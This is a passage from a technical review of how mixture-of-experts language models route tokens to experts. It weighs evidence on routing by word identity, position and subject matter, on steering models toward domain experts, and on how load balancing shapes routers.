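The most direct recent evidence for routing by word comes from *Semantic Parallelism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They tried to predict which experts a token would use in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so that they could save time by placing tokens and experts on the same processor. Their prediction ignored context and named the experts that the token had used most often. DeepSeek-V2-Lite selects six experts per token. The median prediction got all six right in layers 1, 6 and 11, and five right in layers 16, 21 and 26.

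Rare tokens can inflate such scores. If a token occurs only once in the sample, the experts it used most often are the ones it used that time. But the predictions were useful in practice. Li and colleagues report that using them for scheduling raised the share of expert use that stayed on the same processor by 15.4% over the methods they compared it with.

Word frequency is another possible explanation for the grammatical patterns. Function words such as "are" and "of" are also the most common words, so a router that had learned only to separate common words from rare ones would appear to sort words by grammar. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) matched 15 pairs of function and content words with similar frequencies and found that the router still separated the two classes in every layer, with scores between 0.18 and 0.46 on a scale from −1 to 1.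 Frequency therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least in the model it studied. The router could still be responding to individual words rather than to their grammatical class.

Silvestre Lopez later compared OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE and found that experts in all three specialized mainly by the kind of token, such as punctuation, capitalized words, function words or content words. Across the three models, the strongest topic preference of any expert was only 1.6 to 2.3 times the uniform baseline, which is a low maximum for models with 1,024 to 1,728 routed experts each.

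How low a ratio of 2.3 is depends on the number of topics. If there are 4 equally common topics, an expert that gets 2.3 times an even share of its tokens from one topic gets 58% of them from that topic. With 20 equally common topics, the same ratio means only 12%.

### Three meanings of "position"

Researchers use "position" to mean a token's place in the sequence, its adjacency to the previous token, or a layer's depth in the network. The evidence differs for each.

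The evidence that routers send early and late tokens to different experts is weak. Xue and colleagues saw some differences between positions in OpenMoE, but these may reflect vocabulary, since the beginning of a document tends to contain different words from the middle. OpenMoE also drops tokens late in a sequence, but only because earlier tokens have filled the expert, so these drops aren't evidence that the router sorts tokens by position.

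In *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers*, Bershatsky and Oseledets (2025) argue that routers do use position. They trained a classifier to find a token's place in a 256-token sequence from the vectors in OLMoE's first expert layer. It identified the correct half of the sequence 91.7% of the time and the correct quarter 75.9% of the time, but the exact position only 3.6% of the time. It could not tell odd positions from even ones.

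This shows that rough position is available to the router, which is a simple function of the same kind. But the router may not use it, because a router can ignore much of the information in its input. A better test would move the same passage to different places in a sequence, keep the relevant context fixed, and check whether the selected experts change.

**Adjacency.** Neighboring tokens share experts more often than chance would predict. This finding is well established, but how large the effect seems depends on how researchers describe it. *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in Qwen1.5-MoE, the top expert changes from one token to the next 93% of the time, even within a single reasoning step or function. With 60 experts, random routing would give 98.3%. The paper treats these figures as nearly equal and concludes that the router handles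 almost every token independently.

The same figures mean that the top expert repeats 7% of the time, about four times the chance rate of 1.7%. In Mixtral's middle layer, repetition is much more common, but only about twice the chance rate. The absolute rate matters to an engineer who wants to keep one expert loaded for several tokens, while the comparison with chance matters to a researcher looking for structure in the routing.

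Bershatsky and Oseledets also found that expert use in OLMoE stays correlated over longer stretches of text than it would under random routing, and that this effect is strongest in the middle layers. The router receives only the current token's hidden state, not the previous token's expert assignment, so neighboring tokens probably share experts because they share context or because the same token repeats, as in indented code.

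**Depth.** The best-supported finding is that token identity matters most in the early layers. Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which selects 8 of 256 experts, write hundreds of solutions to the same programming task. They aligned the solutions and compared the experts used at corresponding places, separating places where the solutions had the same token from places where they had different ones. These are the Jaccard overlaps between solutions that compiled to different programs:

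| Layer | Same token | Different tokens | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.016 |
| 14 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.016 |
| 38 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.016 |

An overlap of 0.71 means sharing between six and seven of the eight experts, and 0.10 means sharing one or two. The token therefore largely determines the route in the first layer. By layer 14, occurrences of the same token in different solutions share about five experts, and different tokens share about three. Context has more influence there, but token identity still matters in every layer. Hayashi and colleagues criticize OpenMoE's claim that routing is independent of context because its plots show only one layer. Their own test covers a single programming task with a shared prompt, so the contexts were fairly similar. More varied text might further reduce the overlap for identical tokens.

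Other studies agree about the early layers. Li and colleagues found that the choice of experts was harder to predict from the token alone in later layers. Antoine and colleagues removed parts of the routing path from their classifier's input. In DBRX, DeepSeek-MoE and Phi-3.5-MoE, removing the first layers reduced accuracy more than removing the last.

The evidence is less clear for the last layers. Silvestre Lopez describes a U-shaped curve in all three models, with experts most selective at the beginning and end of the network. Jiang and colleagues also saw the clearest syntactic patterns in Mixtral's first and last layers, where the hidden states are closest to the input and output words. But the scores Li and colleagues report have not risen again by layer 26, and the overlap for identical tokens in the table keeps falling.

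*Self-Routing* (2026) reports the opposite for the early layers. Its model has no separate router weights and takes expert scores directly from part of the hidden state. The lists of each expert's most frequent tokens were noisier in early layers, and stable groups of punctuation, function words and numbers appeared from the middle layers onward. The cause may be the unusual router, or it may be the method of analysis, since a list of an expert's 20 most frequent tokens shows little about the other tokens it processes.

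### What these studies leave open

The findings of the two most cited analyses, of Mixtral and OpenMoE, may not apply to other models. Xue and colleagues found clear token-identity routing in OpenMoE and DeepSeek-MoE, but not in Mixtral. They suggest that Mistral AI probably built Mixtral by upcycling, which means copying the feed-forward layers of an earlier dense model, in this case Mistral 7B, to create the experts. Experts that start as copies may remain similar, so separating tokens by word or subject would bring little benefit. Xue and colleagues' evidence for upcycling is a social media post, and the Mixtral paper does not mention it. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also consider upcycling the likely reason Mixtral shows so little specialization when reports on other open models describe differences between domains.

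Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute OpenMoE's result, which conflicts with their own comparison of "apple" in two contexts, to insufficient training. The model was weak, scoring about 26% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. But they did not test this explanation by training a similar model for longer, and weak training cannot easily account for the strong influence of token identity that Li and colleagues found in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The difference between layers is a more likely reason for at least part of the disagreement.

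Even if a router chose experts by word alone, the experts' outputs could still depend on context. If "bank" always goes to the same eight experts, its hidden state still varies with the surrounding text, so those experts can return different outputs. One might raise the probability of words that often follow "bank" in any text, while another might respond only when the context is financial. An expert that appears, from the tokens it receives, to handle only common nouns could therefore contain knowledge of finance.

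## When do experts follow subject matter?

The clearest signs of experts that follow subject matter come from OLMoE. Muennighoff and colleagues applied the same analysis to OLMoE and Mixtral, and found strong preferences for certain kinds of text among OLMoE's experts and almost none among Mixtral's. Other teams have since tried to improve models' answers by steering tokens towards the experts that seem to specialize in a subject.

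### Domain preferences in OLMoE

Muennighoff and colleagues compared the share of each domain's tokens sent to each expert with the 12.5% expected by chance. For text from distinctive sources, many experts were far above or below that level. The most extreme case was in layer 0, where the first expert received nearly 100% of the tokens from arXiv papers, although each of those tokens also went to seven other experts.

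In layer 7, roughly halfway through the network, arXiv papers and GitHub code often used the same experts, so even strong preferences don't always separate one field from another.

C4, a general web crawl, used the experts much more evenly. Muennighoff and colleagues take this as a sign that load balancing works as intended. But C4 mixes many subjects, so expert use could average out across the dataset even if a page of recipes and a page of case law use different experts.

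The mix of training data may also contribute to the contrast, because the balancing penalty discourages strong preferences less for rare kinds of text. Web pages supplied about 95% of OLMoE's training tokens, program code about 2.5%, and arXiv about 0.5%. If a router sends every arXiv token to one expert, that expert's share of all traffic rises by less than half a percentage point, which barely changes the penalty. Sending every web token to one expert would increase the penalty sharply.

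### Can vocabulary explain the preferences?

To see which words each expert handles, Muennighoff and colleagues took each token type and calculated how often a given expert was its top choice. The chance level for this measure is 1.6%. These are some of the experts they list for layer 7, measured on C4:

| Expert | Words the router sends there most consistently |
|---|---|
| 3 | brother (91%), daughter (78%), father (72%) |
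| 4 | sq (89%), YR (63%), PCR (46%) |
| 7 | Jesus (98%), God (90%), Lord (76%) |
| 23 | Therefore (55%), So (46%), But (38%) |
| 43 | Iraq (95%), Iran (92%), Egypt (86%) |

Most of these groups are more closely tied to meaning than the groups of punctuation marks and pronouns that earlier studies found. They also explain some of the domain preferences. Expert 3 is among the three most active experts in layer 7 for books, where family words are common. Expert 4, which favors measurements and units, is among the experts shared by arXiv and GitHub, and it is rarely active for books. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that domain and vocabulary specialization are closely linked, because domains usually have distinct word distributions.

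The percentages show how often a word is routed to a given expert, but not what else that expert processes. Expert 3 is the top choice for 91% of the occurrences of "brother", but an average expert is the top choice for 1.6% of all tokens, and family words are probably much rarer than that, so most of the tokens that expert 3 processes must be other words.

Technical vocabulary is unlikely to explain the arXiv result in layer 0. A research paper contains thousands of ordinary words such as "the" and "of", and nearly all of its tokens went to the same expert. If that expert received a roughly even share of C4, the router must have sent the same common words to different experts depending on the surrounding text. This is surprising in a first layer, where other studies found that token identity largely determines the route. Comparing the routing of common words in the two sources would show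 whether this happened.

In later layers, the effects of vocabulary and subject matter on routing are harder to separate. Muennighoff and colleagues found that vocabulary specialization grew with depth, and that routing in late layers depended more on the token the model was about to predict than on the input token. That prediction draws on all the preceding text, so a router that sends a token to expert 7 because the next word is likely to be "Christ" is responding to the subject of the passage as well as to a word.

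OLMoE's routing settled early. After 5,000 training steps, or about 20 billion of the 5.1 trillion tokens, up to about 60% of the experts selected for a given token were the same as at the end of training, or about five of the eight, compared with one expected by chance. After 40% of training, the figure was about 80%. The top-scoring expert took longer to settle than the set of eight, and layer 0 took much longer than the other layers.

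A model at 20 billion tokens has seen less than half a percent of its training text, so much of the division of labor among experts existed before the model had learned most of its specialist knowledge. This suggests that the router first divided tokens by easily detected properties. The experts could then have learned what suited the tokens they were receiving.

### Why Mixtral stays near chance

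In Mixtral, every expert received close to 25% of the tokens, the share expected by chance, in every domain and layer that Muennighoff and colleagues examined. Jiang and colleagues also found no obvious pattern by topic in their original analysis. OLMoE also had stronger vocabulary specialization than Mixtral.

Like Xue and colleagues, Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Mixtral's experts began as copies of one dense network, which may limit how far they can move apart. The arithmetic of Mixtral's router shows why copying could have this effect. If experts 1 and 2 are both copies of a network E, and their weights sum to one, the layer's output is

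g₁E(x) + g₂E(x) = E(x)

At the start of training, the result is the same whichever two experts the router selects, so the prediction error does not favor one expert for chemistry and another for poetry. The experts become different only as they train on different tokens.

Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model trained from scratch eventually outperformed one whose experts began as identical copies. They think limited specialization among the copies is the likely reason, but the performance gap doesn't establish how similar those experts remained.

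The size of the experts may matter too. Each Mixtral expert processes a quarter of all tokens on average, so it has less room to specialize narrowly than OLMoE's smaller experts do. To separate the effects of copying and size, researchers would need two models with the same shape and training data, one trained from copies and one from scratch.

### What developers report about their own models

DeepSeek (2024) made a more controlled comparison in its DeepSeek-V3 technical report, training two models with 16 billion parameters each. One had a load-balancing loss that applied to each sequence separately, which tends to spread a subject across all the experts, much as balancing within small groups may have spread languages in ST-MoE. The other, trained without this loss, balanced its experts only over a larger batch of mixed text.

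DeepSeek plotted how heavily each model used each of its experts on three kinds of text from The Pile. The model without the balancing loss had the more specialized pattern. The appendix gives plots but no overall score, so the size of the difference is hard to compare with the preferences in OLMoE. But the two models came from one developer and differed in how they balanced their experts, so comparing them gives better evidence about causes than comparing OLMoE with Mixtral.

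rednote-hilab's *dots.llm1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 142 billion parameters that uses both approaches. The model adjusts a bias on each expert's score to keep traffic even, and a further loss prevents extreme imbalance within a sequence. It selects 6 of 128 routed experts for each token and adds 2 shared ones. The introduction describes mixture-of-experts models in general as having experts that specialize in different aspects of the data, which is a common way to explain the design and not a measurement of this model.

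The developer also released versions of dots.llm1 saved after every trillion tokens of training. Researchers could use them to test whether routing settles as early in dots.llm1 as it does in OLMoE, which is about a twentieth of the size.

### Differences between model families

Newer models also differ in how far their experts follow subject matter. In *DBES*, Wang, Lu and colleagues compared five large models on nine datasets, including mathematics, medicine, law, finance and two kinds of programming task. They used five metrics:

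| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Routing specialization | How far a domain's use of the experts departs from even use |
| Domain isolation | How little a domain's pattern of expert use resembles the patterns of other domains |
| Normalized effective rank | How varied the patterns of expert use are across a model's layers |
| Routing stiffness | How weakly the router's choices line up with random noise |
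| N-gram expertise | How often at least one expert stays active through n consecutive tokens |

The first two metrics show a clear division between the Qwen3 models and the others. The ranges cover all nine datasets.

| Model | Routing specialization | Domain isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.43–0.95 | 0.44–0.64 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.47–1.09 | 0.38–0.58 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.49–0.99 | 0.37–0.58 |
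| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.10–0.31 | 0.22–0.40 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.15–0.47 | 0.26–0.42 |

Wang, Lu and colleagues describe the Qwen3 models as modular, and DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.6 as relying on distributed collaboration. On medical text, Qwen3-235B has a routing specialization of 0.99. If the scores use natural logarithms, that is as concentrated as using 48 of its 128 experts evenly and none of the others, while DeepSeek-R1's score of 0.31 corresponds to about 188 of 256. "Modular" is a strong word for these scores, because both models use some experts more than others for medical text, but neither has a small set of experts specific to it.

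All five models had their lowest isolation on a general knowledge dataset covering many disciplines, which fits the even pattern Muennighoff and colleagues found for C4.

It isn't clear why the families differ. The Qwen3 models have no shared experts, while DeepSeek-R1 has one. The usual argument for shared experts is that they free the routed experts to specialize, but that would lead to the opposite result. The families also differ in training data, balancing method and number of experts.

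Even in a model with distinctive routing patterns for each domain, the active experts keep changing from token to token. At least one expert stayed active through ten consecutive tokens in only 0.46% to 0.73% of cases, depending on the model. This is more often than expected by chance, but it means a medical question does not activate a medical expert that stays on until the end of the answer.

To check whether grammar could explain their results, Wang, Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on only proper nouns and technical terms. Their metrics changed little, and consistency over five tokens rose from 2.89% to 3.47%, so punctuation and function words are an unlikely explanation. Vocabulary could still explain the results, because names and technical terms are the words that differ most between subjects. Restricting the analysis to function words would be a stronger test.

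*MoEXViz* also found a difference between models in its small comparison of biomedical and legal prompts. In OLMoE, 6 of 8 final-layer experts differed between the two subjects, while in DeepSeek-MoE only 2 of 6 did. Two random sets of 8 experts out of 64 would differ by about 7 experts, so OLMoE's result is close to what a router with no subject preferences would produce. DeepSeek-MoE's result is less likely to occur by chance and suggests that both subjects use some of the same experts.

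An expert that strongly prefers one subject may also handle others. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) identified the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select each expert, and sorted features into about 50 groups by meaning. For an expert devoted to one domain, all 20 should fall into a single group. On average, they fell into 10.8 groups in OLMoE's last layer and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 16.6 if the features were assigned at random. An expert's features are thus more closely related than they would be by chance, but they still cover many unrelated topics.

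Lasy and colleagues also report that the experts receive text from The Pile's subsets roughly in proportion to each subset's size. This finding is hard to reconcile with a layer-0 expert that receives nearly every arXiv token, unless such experts are rare. Silvestre Lopez found weak topic preferences in OLMoE and two other models, which also suggests that such experts are rare. A source such as arXiv, with its own formatting and notation, may produce far larger preferences than a topic does.

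### Steering towards domain experts

If some experts are especially important for a subject, a model might answer questions on that subject better when the router gives those experts more weight. Do, Le and Tran (2026) tested this in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* on ten models with 3.8 billion to 120 billion parameters.

They first find the tokens that matter most in questions from a domain. For each token, they multiply its embedding by the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the prediction depends on that token. They call the top 15% to 50% "domain-specific" and the rest "common". Each expert then gets a score:

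g(e) = P(e | D) × [P(specific | e) − P(common | e)]

An expert's score in a domain is P(e | D), how often the router selects it there, multiplied by the difference between the shares of its tokens that are and are not domain-specific. If the router selects an expert for 20% of the domain's tokens, and 70% of those are domain-specific, the expert scores 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.08.

The formula includes no other domain, so an expert that receives influential words in mathematics questions could do the same in law and still count as a mathematics expert. The score also behaves oddly when an expert receives mostly common tokens, because the bracket is then negative and more frequent use lowers the score. An expert used for 40% of tokens, 35% of them domain-specific, scores −0.12, while one used for 1% of tokens, 20% of them domain-specific, scores −0.006 and ranks higher.

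To steer a model, Do and colleagues multiply the router's weights for the chosen experts by a constant. In the test on all ten models, they tripled one expert's weight and used a tenth of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. Every model improved, by 3% to 45%.

They then tested four models more fully, steering about 1% of the experts. Their comparisons were RICE, which steers towards experts associated with reasoning, and ordinary fine-tuning. These are average accuracies over mathematics, biology, physics and chemistry in MMLU-Pro:

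| Model | Original | RICE | Fine-tuned | Steered to domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 81.7% | 82.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% | 66.9% | 66.6% | 69.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63.4% | 61.0% | 60.5% | 67.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 69.8% | 82.1% | 81.2% | 84.4% |

Do and colleagues also report gains on what they call non-target domains, which are different tests in the same subjects. On the biology, physics and chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, average gains ranged from 4.8 points for Qwen3-30B-Thinking to 27.1 points for GPT-OSS-20B. On the AIME mathematics competition, two models gained between 12.3 and 27.3 points. The experts chosen on one test therefore helped on others, though some samples were tiny. The GPQA biology scores move in steps of about 5.3 points, which implies 19 questions, so two of the four biology gains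 each amount to one extra correct answer.

GPT-OSS-120B's results suggest that steering may do something other than bring in subject knowledge. Its chemistry score rose from 50.2% to 79.2% with domain steering, but also to 78.0% with RICE and 79.8% with fine-tuning. Since three quite different changes gave almost the same gain, the original model probably already contained the chemistry knowledge and scored lower for some other reason, such as poor reasoning or unfinished answers.

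The results also depended heavily on the settings. GPT-OSS-20B scored 76.4% in biology without steering. Boosting 20 experts raised the score to 78.7%, but boosting 5, 10 or 50 lowered it to about 74%. When Do and colleagues multiplied the weights of the 20 experts by 0.1, the model scored 77.0%. If those experts held the model's knowledge of biology, reducing their weights that much should have lowered the score below 76.4%.

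### Domain experts and driver experts

Hu, Li and colleagues (*What Gets Activated*, 2026) distinguish an expert's preference for a domain from its influence on the output. They studied Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE on three "domains": dialogue from a television comedy, labelled by emotion; school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test; and MMLU, which itself covers 57 subjects. The domains differ in task and format as well as subject.

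One study identifies domain experts by combining how often the router selects an expert with how certain the router is when it does. To find driver experts, the study adds a small disturbance to the router's scores, runs the model again, and measures the KL divergence between the original and new next-token predictions. An expert is a driver if disturbing its score changes the prediction a lot. The disturbance tests sensitivity to the router's weights and is a milder intervention than ablation.

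In all three models, most active experts were generalists. Driver experts had the most influence in the middle layers. In MMLU, domain experts responded to words such as "treaty" and "hypertension", while driver experts responded to words such as "how" and "because".

Hu and colleagues then raised or lowered the scores of each group, for example by multiplying them by 1.2 or 0.8. They report average gains of 2.08% from boosting domain experts and 3.00% from boosting driver experts. These are the accuracies for two of the domains:

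| Task and model | Unchanged | Domain experts raised | Domain experts lowered | Driver experts raised | Driver experts lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, Mixtral | 51.4% | 54.6% | 44.1% | 56.9% | 43.1% |
| Emotion, DeepSeek-MoE | 60.8% | 62.4% | 55.3% | 64.4% | 51.5% |
| Emotion, Qwen1.5-MoE | 61.3% | 62.5% | 54.2% | 64.3% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, Mixtral | 63.2% | 64.2% | 63.0% | 63.7% | 62.5% |
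| MMLU, DeepSeek-MoE | 47.6% | 48.7% | 45.5% | 47.9% | 47.0% |
| MMLU, Qwen1.5-MoE | 60.1% | 61.1% | 59.0% | 61.1% | 59.1% |

On emotion labels, driver experts mattered more than domain experts, and lowering either group hurt much more than raising it helped. On MMLU, where specialist knowledge should matter most, all the effects were about two points or less.

The mathematics results are less reliable. Raising domain experts and raising driver experts gave identical accuracies to four decimal places in all three models, but lowering them gave different accuracies, so one row may be an error. The starting scores are also puzzling, because Hu and colleagues report 84.6% for DeepSeek-MoE and 81.2% for Qwen1.5-MoE, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues measured 18.5% and 13.5% for the same base models on GSM8K.

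Hu and colleagues also consider Mixtral the most specialized of their three models, which seems to contradict the comparison with OLMoE. They base this on experts with unusually low scores on their combined measure. But by their definition, a high score indicates an expert that the router selects often and with certainty, so low scores are weak evidence of specialization.

### What a gain from steering can show

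Steering changes how much each existing expert contributes without adding knowledge to the model, so a gain shows that the router's usual weights were not the best ones for those questions. The boosted experts could raise a chemistry score by supplying facts about chemistry, but they could equally do so by making the model check its working, keep to the required answer format, or stop guessing early.

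Researchers have also trained the router to favor chosen experts, but it is unclear whether the choice of experts improved the results. Wang, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on 4.5 billion tokens of medical and legal text, adding a term to the loss that favored experts they had selected using their metrics. Accuracy in those fields rose from 66% to 94.48%, and the average on general benchmarks rose by 10%. But fine-tuning on that much medical and legal text would probably help whichever experts received it. To test whether the selection mattered, researchers would have to repeat the training without the extra term, or with experts chosen at random.

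For steering, the equivalent control is to boost random experts that the router selects equally often. Testing each group of experts on the other group's subject would be more informative still. If boosting the mathematics experts improves mathematics and leaves law unchanged, and boosting the law experts does the reverse, each group contributes something specific to its subject. If boosting either group improves both subjects, the experts are generally useful and just happened to score highly on a mathematics or law test. Do and colleagues' tests on other mathematics and science questions cannot distinguish these cases. Neither can Hu and colleagues' results, because they measure each group only on the task that identified it.

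## What determines which experts a token is sent to?

A router's only input is the token's hidden state. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick therefore argue that specialization comes from the hidden states and not from the routing mechanism. They say two legal documents use the same experts because the model represents them similarly, so the router need not have learned to recognize law. They support this with two mathematical results and tests on several open models. However, experiments on load balancing show that models with the same design and training data can specialize to quite different degrees, which complicates this explanation.

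### Similar hidden states get similar scores

The router multiplies the hidden state x by a table of weights W, which has one row per expert. This operation is linear, so the difference between two tokens' scores depends only on the difference between their hidden states:

Wx₁ − Wx₂ = W(x₁ − x₂)

If the hidden states are close, so are the scores. Proposition 1 puts a limit on how far apart the scores can be:

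‖Wx₁ − Wx₂‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ × ‖Π(x₁ − x₂)‖ + ‖W(I − Π)(x₁ − x₂)‖

The left side is the distance between the two tokens' lists of scores. Π keeps only the r main directions, those that capture most of the hidden states in a sample of text, and I − Π keeps everything else. The right side therefore has three parts:

- ‖Π(x₁ − x₂)‖ is the distance between the hidden states along the main directions.
- ‖WΠ‖ is the largest factor by which the router can magnify such a distance.
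- ‖W(I − Π)(x₁ − x₂)‖ is the effect of any difference outside the main directions.

In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with r set to 1,200, hidden states differed very little outside the main directions, so the last part was negligible.

Similar scores do not guarantee the same experts, though, because top-k routing has a sharp cutoff. If two experts score 1.01 and 1.00, a tiny change can reverse their order. When Wang and colleagues removed the "negligible" directions, keeping only 1,200 of 2,048, the top expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens.

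### Why different hidden states can share experts

Proposition 1 sets only an upper limit, so it allows distant hidden states to get identical scores. Suppose hidden states have three numbers and a layer has two experts, with router weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The hidden states (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −4) are far apart, but both give scores of 2 and 1, because neither expert's score depends on the third number.

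Wang and colleagues found this pattern in the middle layers of five models. For every pair of tokens in 16 web texts, they plotted the distance between the hidden states against the distance between the router scores. The points formed a triangle. Pairs with similar hidden states all had similar scores, while pairs with very different hidden states had scores anywhere from nearly identical to far apart. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues call similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but it isn't necessary, because some pairs with very different hidden states also had similar scores.

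The same relationship held for whole texts. In a comparison of 100 general web texts and 100 mathematical ones, similar texts used similar experts. Texts from different collections had less similar hidden states than texts from the same collection, which gives a simple explanation for the domain preferences that other studies report.

The number of experts limits how much of a hidden state can affect routing. With 64 experts and hidden states of 1,024 numbers, at most 64 independent directions can influence the routing scores, and at least 960 cannot. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) separated these two parts in six models. Information about language, token identity and position was mainly in the part that cannot affect routing, especially in the middle layers.

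A token's identity could be easier to read from the larger part and still influence routing through the smaller one, because a classifier can recover more from 960 directions than from 64. This would reconcile the result with the evidence that identical tokens tend to share experts at every depth.

The router also relies on directions in the hidden states other than the main ones. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) tried to reconstruct expert choices in four models from two equally large sets of directions. The main directions of the hidden states recovered between 41% and 80% of the choices, depending on the model, while the router's own directions recovered about 99% or more. Two tokens can therefore have similar hidden states overall and still be sent to different experts.

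### How balancing changes the router

Proposition 2 concerns what happens when all the hidden states in a batch have something in common. It describes each one as a shared part plus an individual part:

xᵢ = μ + ξᵢ

Here μ is the same for every token, and the individual parts ξᵢ average out to zero. Suppose μ adds 3 points to expert 1's score and 1 point to expert 2's. Expert 1 then starts with a two-point advantage for every token and receives too much traffic. A balancing penalty pushes the router's weights to remove this advantage, until

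w₁ · μ ≈ w₂ · μ ≈ … ≈ w_E · μ

where E is the number of experts. If μ adds 2 points to every score, it no longer affects which experts win. The router then separates tokens only by their individual parts.

The proof uses a simpler penalty than real models do, the squared gap between each expert's average probability and 1/E. It also assumes that the scores are small and that training optimizes the router for balance alone. Real training mainly rewards good predictions, so Wang and colleagues expect the effect to be only partial.

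They found signs of this suppression in gpt-oss-20b, which they describe as trained with a balancing loss and the AdamW optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights). The hidden states of different tokens became more alike with depth, but from about layer 11 the router's outputs did not, because the router gave little weight to the shared direction. Trinity-Mini, trained without that loss and with the Muon optimizer, showed no sign of suppression. But its hidden states did not become more alike with depth either, so its router had less of a shared direction to suppress.

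The comparison cannot separate the effect of balancing from that of the optimizer. DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight have the same architecture and show the same contrast, but they also differ in both balancing and optimizer. The optimizer may well matter by itself. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, in *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training*, argue that even a random router spreads tokens evenly if the tokens' hidden states are diverse enough.

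Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, made a cleaner comparison. They trained two models with about a billion parameters from the same starting weights, on about 50 billion tokens each. One used a balancing loss, together with a small penalty on large router scores. The other used only a bias on each expert's score, which training adjusts separately from the router's weights. The researchers then measured how similar the experts' router weights were to one another, where 1 means that they point in the same direction:

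| Layer | With balancing loss | With biases only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

When a model is trained on prediction error alone, each token changes the router weights of only the experts that processed it. The balancing loss depends on every expert's probability, so with it each token changes the router weights of all the experts, and those weights all pick up a component of the average hidden state.

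Ahrac and colleagues argue that this erodes specialization. The similarity figures alone aren't enough to show that, because a component shared by all the router weights adds the same amount to every expert's score and doesn't affect which experts are chosen. Proposition 2 predicts this outcome. To show a loss of specialization, researchers would also have to compare how the two models route different kinds of text.

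### Testing the account on words, problems and prompts

If hidden states determine routing, context should matter more in deeper layers, where attention has had more chance to change the hidden states. Wang and colleagues' "apple" comparison and their test of a six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical texts both fit this prediction.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, provide independent evidence from long reasoning texts. They had models solve the same problems many times and compared routing when each solution produced a particular token. For the token that ends a Qwen model's answer, fewer than 5% of the most similar routes came from a different problem. For the marker that opens gpt-oss's final answer, routes separated low, medium and high reasoning effort with under 1% mixing. They recorded routing at the step that predicts the token,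 so the input token could still vary, at least in the Qwen test. Even so, routing clearly carried information about the problem and the kind of reasoning.

Other experiments by Wang and colleagues show how hard these patterns are to interpret. They took solutions to 30 problems from a February 2025 mathematics contest, HMMT, written by 60 models, and passed them through three mixture-of-experts models. They then compared the smallest sets of experts that together handled 80% of the traffic. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60% of these experts, and solutions to different problems by the same model shared about as many. Only repeated attempts at the same problem by the same model shared clearly more.

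The writer's style affected routing about as much as the choice of problem did. But every text was a mathematics solution, so the test does not show whether mathematics and law use different experts.

The 60% figure should also be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If a model used all its experts equally, the set handling 80% of the traffic would contain about 80% of them. Two random sets of that size would share about 64% of all experts and together include about 96%, for an overlap of about 67%. Models actually use their experts less evenly, which makes the sets smaller and lowers the overlap expected by chance. Without knowing the size of the sets, it is hard to tell how much of the overlap reflects shared content.

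Wang and colleagues also compared pairs of prompts on the model Ling-mini. One pair asked about different concepts in the same style, another asked for a plain and a mathematical explanation of one concept, and a third asked for solutions to competition problems in different languages. Expert use was nearly identical within each pair while the model processed the prompts. Once it began to answer, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others.

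The most extreme case was in the deep layers of gpt-oss-20b, where a question from Humanity's Last Exam (a test of expert knowledge) and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used almost the same experts until the model began to answer the question. To test whether the unused experts mattered, the researchers kept only the 12 of 32 experts in each of the last two layers that were busiest on a single handwritten paragraph. This raised the prediction loss on prompts by less than 10% for four topics, but the loss rose substantially when the text included the model's answers.

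Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is the fixed format of gpt-oss's replies. The model begins its reasoning with the same few tokens whatever the question, and hidden states in the last layers may already reflect that opening. In support of this explanation, the effect was weaker when they removed the formatting that marks the text as a chat, and they found nothing comparable in ERNIE-4.5, a chat model that does not write out its reasoning first. The explanation also fits the finding in OLMoE that late routing depends more on the predicted token than on the input token. Two subjects may therefore appear to share all their experts in a study of specialization because the model is about to write the same words for both.

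### Balancing over a few texts or many

Developers train large models on many processors at once, each handling a small part of the batch. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that most open training software calculates the load-balancing penalty separately for each part. Each part may contain only a few sequences, often from a single source.

Suppose a layer has two experts, and the router sends all of a code sequence to expert 1 and all of a poetry sequence to expert 2. If the software calculates the penalty N Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ for each sequence separately, the penalty is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, the worst possible value. If the software calculates it for both sequences together, each expert has half the traffic, and the penalty is 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1, the best possible value.

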